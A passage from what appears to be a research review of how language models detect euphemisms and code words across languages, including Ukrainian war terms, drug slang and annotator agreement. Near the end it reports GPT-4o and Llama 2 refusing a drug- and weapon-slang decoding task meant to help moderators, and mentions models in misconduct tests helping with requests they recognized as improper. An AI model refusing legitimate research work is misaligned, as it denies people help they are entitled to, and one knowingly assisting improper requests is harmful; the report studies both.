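### Other languages

Researchers have since built similar collections in Chinese, Spanish, Yorùbá and Turkish. Sammartino, Barak and colleagues (2025) used these and the English one in *When Does Language Transfer Help?* to test whether training a model to detect euphemisms in one language improves its detection in another. When trained on a single language, the multilingual model XLM-R scored from 0.768 in Spanish to 0.878 in Chinese. Training it on a different language first raised its score in only 9 of the 20 possible pairings. An older model, mBERT, improved in 15 of the 20, usually by a few points or less.

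The second round of training could also undo much of the first. When XLM-R was trained on Yorùbá and then Chinese, its score on Yorùbá fell from 0.809 to 0.432. Sammartino and colleagues point out that XLM-R's earlier training data included no Yorùbá, so it had little prior knowledge of the language to draw on.

Some euphemisms have no counterpart in another language. Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, sorted Turkish and English terms by whether the other language also has a euphemism for the same thing. Both languages soften "died", for example, but Turkish has no equivalent of "between jobs". A model trained on Turkish labeled a sentence about someone who was "between jobs" and needed welfare as literal. The model also made an error because of memorization. A Turkish phrase that means "four-armed" is also a euphemism for a coffin, and the model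 labeled it a euphemism even in a description of a four-armed goddess.

Biyik and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024, on the task without giving it any examples. The last two rows of the table show how often the model and the human annotators each chose the label "euphemistic".

| | English, shared | English, no counterpart | Turkish, shared | Turkish, no counterpart |
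|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R after training, F1 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o labeled euphemistic | 64.0% | 59.2% | 67.3% | 77.0% |
| Annotators labeled euphemistic | 52.0% | 49.4% | 51.2% | 59.0% |

The two models had nearly the same average scores, 0.77 and 0.75. XLM-R had an advantage because the same term could appear in both its training and test texts. GPT-4o had to answer in one word and could not reason first.

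GPT-4o called too many terms euphemistic in all four groups. The wording of the prompt may have caused part of this, as it may have in the misconduct tests, because the instructions told the model it was a linguist analyzing text for euphemistic language. They also described euphemisms as words that soften subjects like death, illness, firing, bodily functions or sex, and did not mention war or politics.

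GPT-4o's scores are evidence of what a good chat model could do two years ago. OpenAI has replaced it several times since 2024, and newer models may well do better.

### Words from the war in Ukraine

The euphemisms closest to this report's subject are Ukrainian. Dilai, Davydov and colleagues (*Automatic detection of Russia-Ukraine war euphemisms*, 2025) collected 4,258 texts from the web and social media containing words that Ukrainians have used as euphemisms since the full-scale invasion of 2022. A "birdie" can be a drone, a "disco" can be military action, and someone who has gone "to Kobzon's concert" is dead. "Cotton" means an explosion. According to one of the texts, Russian news outlets had to avoid the word "explosion" and used a Russian word for a bang, which is spelled like the word for cotton and was then translated into Ukrainian as cotton.

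The researchers asked three chat models whether the marked term in each text was a euphemism. They asked the question alone, then with a list of the terms, then with a definition of each term's wartime meaning.

| What the model received | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o-mini, F1 | DeepSeek, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.762 |
| The question and a list of terms | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.765 |
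| The question and definitions | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.754 |

These scores are high partly because they are F1 for the euphemistic label only, and two thirds of the texts were euphemistic. A program that always answered "euphemism" would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o's 0.809 with the question alone is hardly better than that, and DeepSeek did worse. GPT-4o clearly exceeded this baseline only when given the definitions.

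Given only the question, GPT-4o missed about 27% of the euphemisms, so it erred in the opposite direction from its Turkish and English answers. Given the definitions, it missed about 4%. The list, which named the terms without explaining them, lowered the score, so the model needed the meanings.

GPT-4o had written the definitions itself, so it could apparently produce possible wartime meanings for most of the words. But it did not use those meanings until the researchers included them in the question.

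The definitions helped more with some words than with others. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1 on phrases such as "Kobzon's concert", but those phrases were euphemisms in every text, so it did not have to distinguish between uses. It scored 0.461 on a verb that ordinarily means to work or finish a job and in wartime can mean to shell a target. Annotators considered the verb a euphemism in 46 of 149 texts, while the published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o did so in about 146. Even with a definition showing that the verb could be a euphemism, GPT-4o rarely recognized when it was not one.

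Dilai and colleagues also noticed that the GPT models often gave wrong synonyms or definitions when explaining why a word was a euphemism, even when the label was right. In these cases the models detected the euphemism without correctly identifying its meaning, but their answers still count as fully correct in an F1 score.

Annotators also had trouble with the speaker's point of view. A word like "cotton" sounded mild or even cheerful in reports of Russian losses but harsh in reports of an explosion in a Ukrainian city. They noticed, too, that some words were already becoming harsh through use, which linguists call the euphemism treadmill.

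### Code words for drugs and weapons

People who trade drugs online use code words to avoid moderators. Lee and colleagues do not count these as euphemisms, but other groups do. The code words are at least indirect expressions, and they make a good test of identification because there is a definite right answer.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification*, used sentences from Reddit, Gab and a slang dictionary. There are too few sentences labeled with what their code words mean, so the researchers took sentences that contained a real name, such as "marijuana", hid the name and trained a model to choose it from a list. They then tested the model on sentences in which they had hidden a code word. In one version the model also received a picture and a spoken recording of the word, on the theory that a code word often looks or sounds like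 what it stands for. The table shows how often each system's first choice was right. For the sexual terms, the full system used the recording but no picture.

| System | Drugs (33 choices) | Weapons (9 choices) | Sexual terms (12 choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| BERT with text only | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Hu and colleagues' full system | 32% | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 17% | 42% |

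All of these scores are low because the surrounding text gives too little information about what the code word means. The text-only model received only that text, and a complaint about a drug's price and quality could be about almost any drug. GPT-3.5 also received the code word, but on weapons it scored only slightly better than guessing.

Hu and colleagues could not test GPT-4o because it refused the task, and Llama 2 refused the parts about weapons and sex. This was over-refusal, since the study aimed to help moderators. It also leaves a gap in the evidence, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the words.

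A code word can hide its subject without being mild. "Ice" is no gentler than "methamphetamine", and it hides the drug only from people who do not know what the seller means. "Special treatment" also hid its subject only until too many people learned its meaning. How well a word hides its subject therefore probably depends more on how few readers know its hidden meaning than on how pleasant it sounds.

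The studies support this only indirectly. RoBERTa recovered most of its lost accuracy after seeing a term three times, and GPT-4o improved when given the wartime meanings, while detecting euphemisms by sentiment alone failed. Common words can also have unfamiliar meanings. "Disco" and the verb for finishing a job are ordinary Ukrainian words, and GPT-4o did badly on both even with a definition. The hardest cases may be common words with a second meaning that few people know, since the model has seen the innocent use far more often. A direct test would compare code words that are equally mild but differ in how widely people know their hidden meaning.

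### How far readers agree

To judge whether these models read euphemisms as well as people do, one has to know how well people agree with each other. Percentage agreement is misleading, because two readers who guess will often give the same answer by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In an invented example, two readers label ten sentences. They agree that six are euphemisms and two are literal, and they disagree on the other two.

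- Observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20.
- Together they gave 20 labels, 14 "euphemism" and 6 "literal". The chance that two labels drawn at random from these 20 differ is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.44.
- Alpha is 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.44), or about 0.55.

The readers agreed on 80% of the sentences, but alpha is much lower because they would have agreed on more than half by luck.

*CATs are Fuzzy PETs* reports an average agreement of 71.7% and an alpha of 0.415 across five sets of annotators' labels for 500 texts. The annotators were graduate students in language processing and the researchers themselves, so the figure may not hold for the general public. Sammartino and colleagues cite later measurements on small samples in several languages, ranging from 0.415 to 0.679. *Turkish Delights* (2024) reports 0.693 for two annotators who mostly worked separately on 396 texts. *FEED PETs* (2023), which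 extended the work beyond English, had too few annotators to measure agreement in each language and assumed that it would resemble the American figure.

Much of the disagreement was over whether a term counted as a euphemism, not what it meant. Annotators all understood "slim" as skinny and "overweight" as fat, but only some called the words euphemisms. They also disagreed about terms that have become standard, such as "venereal disease", which could be a polite substitute or just the medical name. Sometimes they did interpret the text differently. When a writer sarcastically called the Americans killed in Benghazi "collateral damage", two of four annotators labeled it a euphemism, and one of those two took it to mean unintended deaths in war. One of the other two took it as a talking point.

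The annotators often agreed on what a word meant but not on whether it was a euphemism. GPT-4o sometimes had the opposite problem, labeling a Ukrainian word correctly but explaining its meaning wrongly.

Agreement was much higher for the Ukrainian war words, at 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. The annotators were expert linguists, which probably helped, but the meanings were also easier to tell apart. "Cotton" refers either to a plant or to an explosion, and the text usually makes clear which. A word like "overweight" refers to the same thing whether or not it is a euphemism, so readers can disagree only about its tone.

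### Why a model's score is not a comparison with people

Lee and colleagues suggest that the best scores in their competition may be "near, if not already at, the level of human agreement". However, the 0.88 score can't be compared directly with the agreement figures of 71.7% and 0.415, because these numbers measure different things.

The people who built the corpus supplied the competition's labels. The teams' systems trained on 1,572 of those labels before predicting 393 more, so they could pick up the labelers' habits, including how they labeled doubtful words like "overweight". The annotators in the agreement study had written instructions but no such training. A system can therefore match the labels more closely than a careful reader without understanding the texts any better.

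Other collections use a majority vote, which creates another problem. Suppose three readers label 100 texts. They all agree on 70, and each of them is the lone dissenter on 10 of the other 30. Then:

- any two of the readers agree on 80 texts;
- each reader agrees with the majority on 90 texts.

A model that matched the majority on 85 texts would look better than people by the first figure and worse by the second, but neither comparison is fair. The first compares the model with a consensus but each person with another individual, who has their own quirks. The second favors the readers, because each reader's own answer counted toward the majority.

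A fair comparison of a model with human readers would leave out one reader at a time and score both that reader and the model against the majority view of the rest. The published scores do not come from such a comparison. Even this would compare the model with annotators, most of whom are linguists or language students, rather than with ordinary readers of press releases.

Majority labels also hide the hard cases. *Turkish Delights* removed every text on which its four annotators split evenly. The remaining texts are easier for a model to get right, and they cannot show whether the model is uncertain where people are divided.

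### Unmarked terms, violence and refusals

Unlike real requests, the texts in the 2022 competition had brackets around the words that might be euphemisms. Several teams improved their scores by making their systems concentrate on those words.

Lee, Gavidia and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for PETs*, tried to find the term without this help. Their program split each text into words and phrases, kept those related to sensitive subjects, replaced each one with similar words and ranked it by how much the replacements changed the tone. The marked euphemism was one of the program's top two choices in 725 of 1,382 texts (52.5%), about twice the rate expected from random selection. The program could not find "between jobs" because it never joined the two words into a phrase. It used older technology than today's chat models, but its task was easier than theirs would be in practice because every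 text contained a euphemism.

The corpus has little about violence, with only 8 euphemistic uses of "neutralize", 11 of "targeted killing" and 6 of "enhanced interrogation techniques", compared with 30 each of "weed" and "disabled". "Targeted killing" and "enhanced interrogation techniques" have no literal uses in the corpus, so a system can get them right by memorizing them. The Turkish and English study included one political term in Turkish, with 11 texts, and three in English, with 83.

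Official euphemisms also fit the test format badly. The model has to judge whether a term is used literally, but an official who writes that the army "relocated" a village may be using the word literally, since the people did end up somewhere else. The sentence misleads because it does not mention that the army used force. A model could correctly label "relocated" as literal and still not understand that the villagers were forced out. Testing whether it understood would require a question about the event rather than the word.

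These scores don't measure whether a model would refuse. Models in the misconduct tests often helped with requests that they had recognized as improper, and GPT-4o declined to decode drug slang for researchers who wanted to help moderators. To test whether detection leads to refusal, researchers could first identify which official euphemisms a model detects and which it misses, then put both kinds into harmful requests that are otherwise alike. If recognition stops a model from helping, it should refuse far more of the requests that contain euphemisms it detects.
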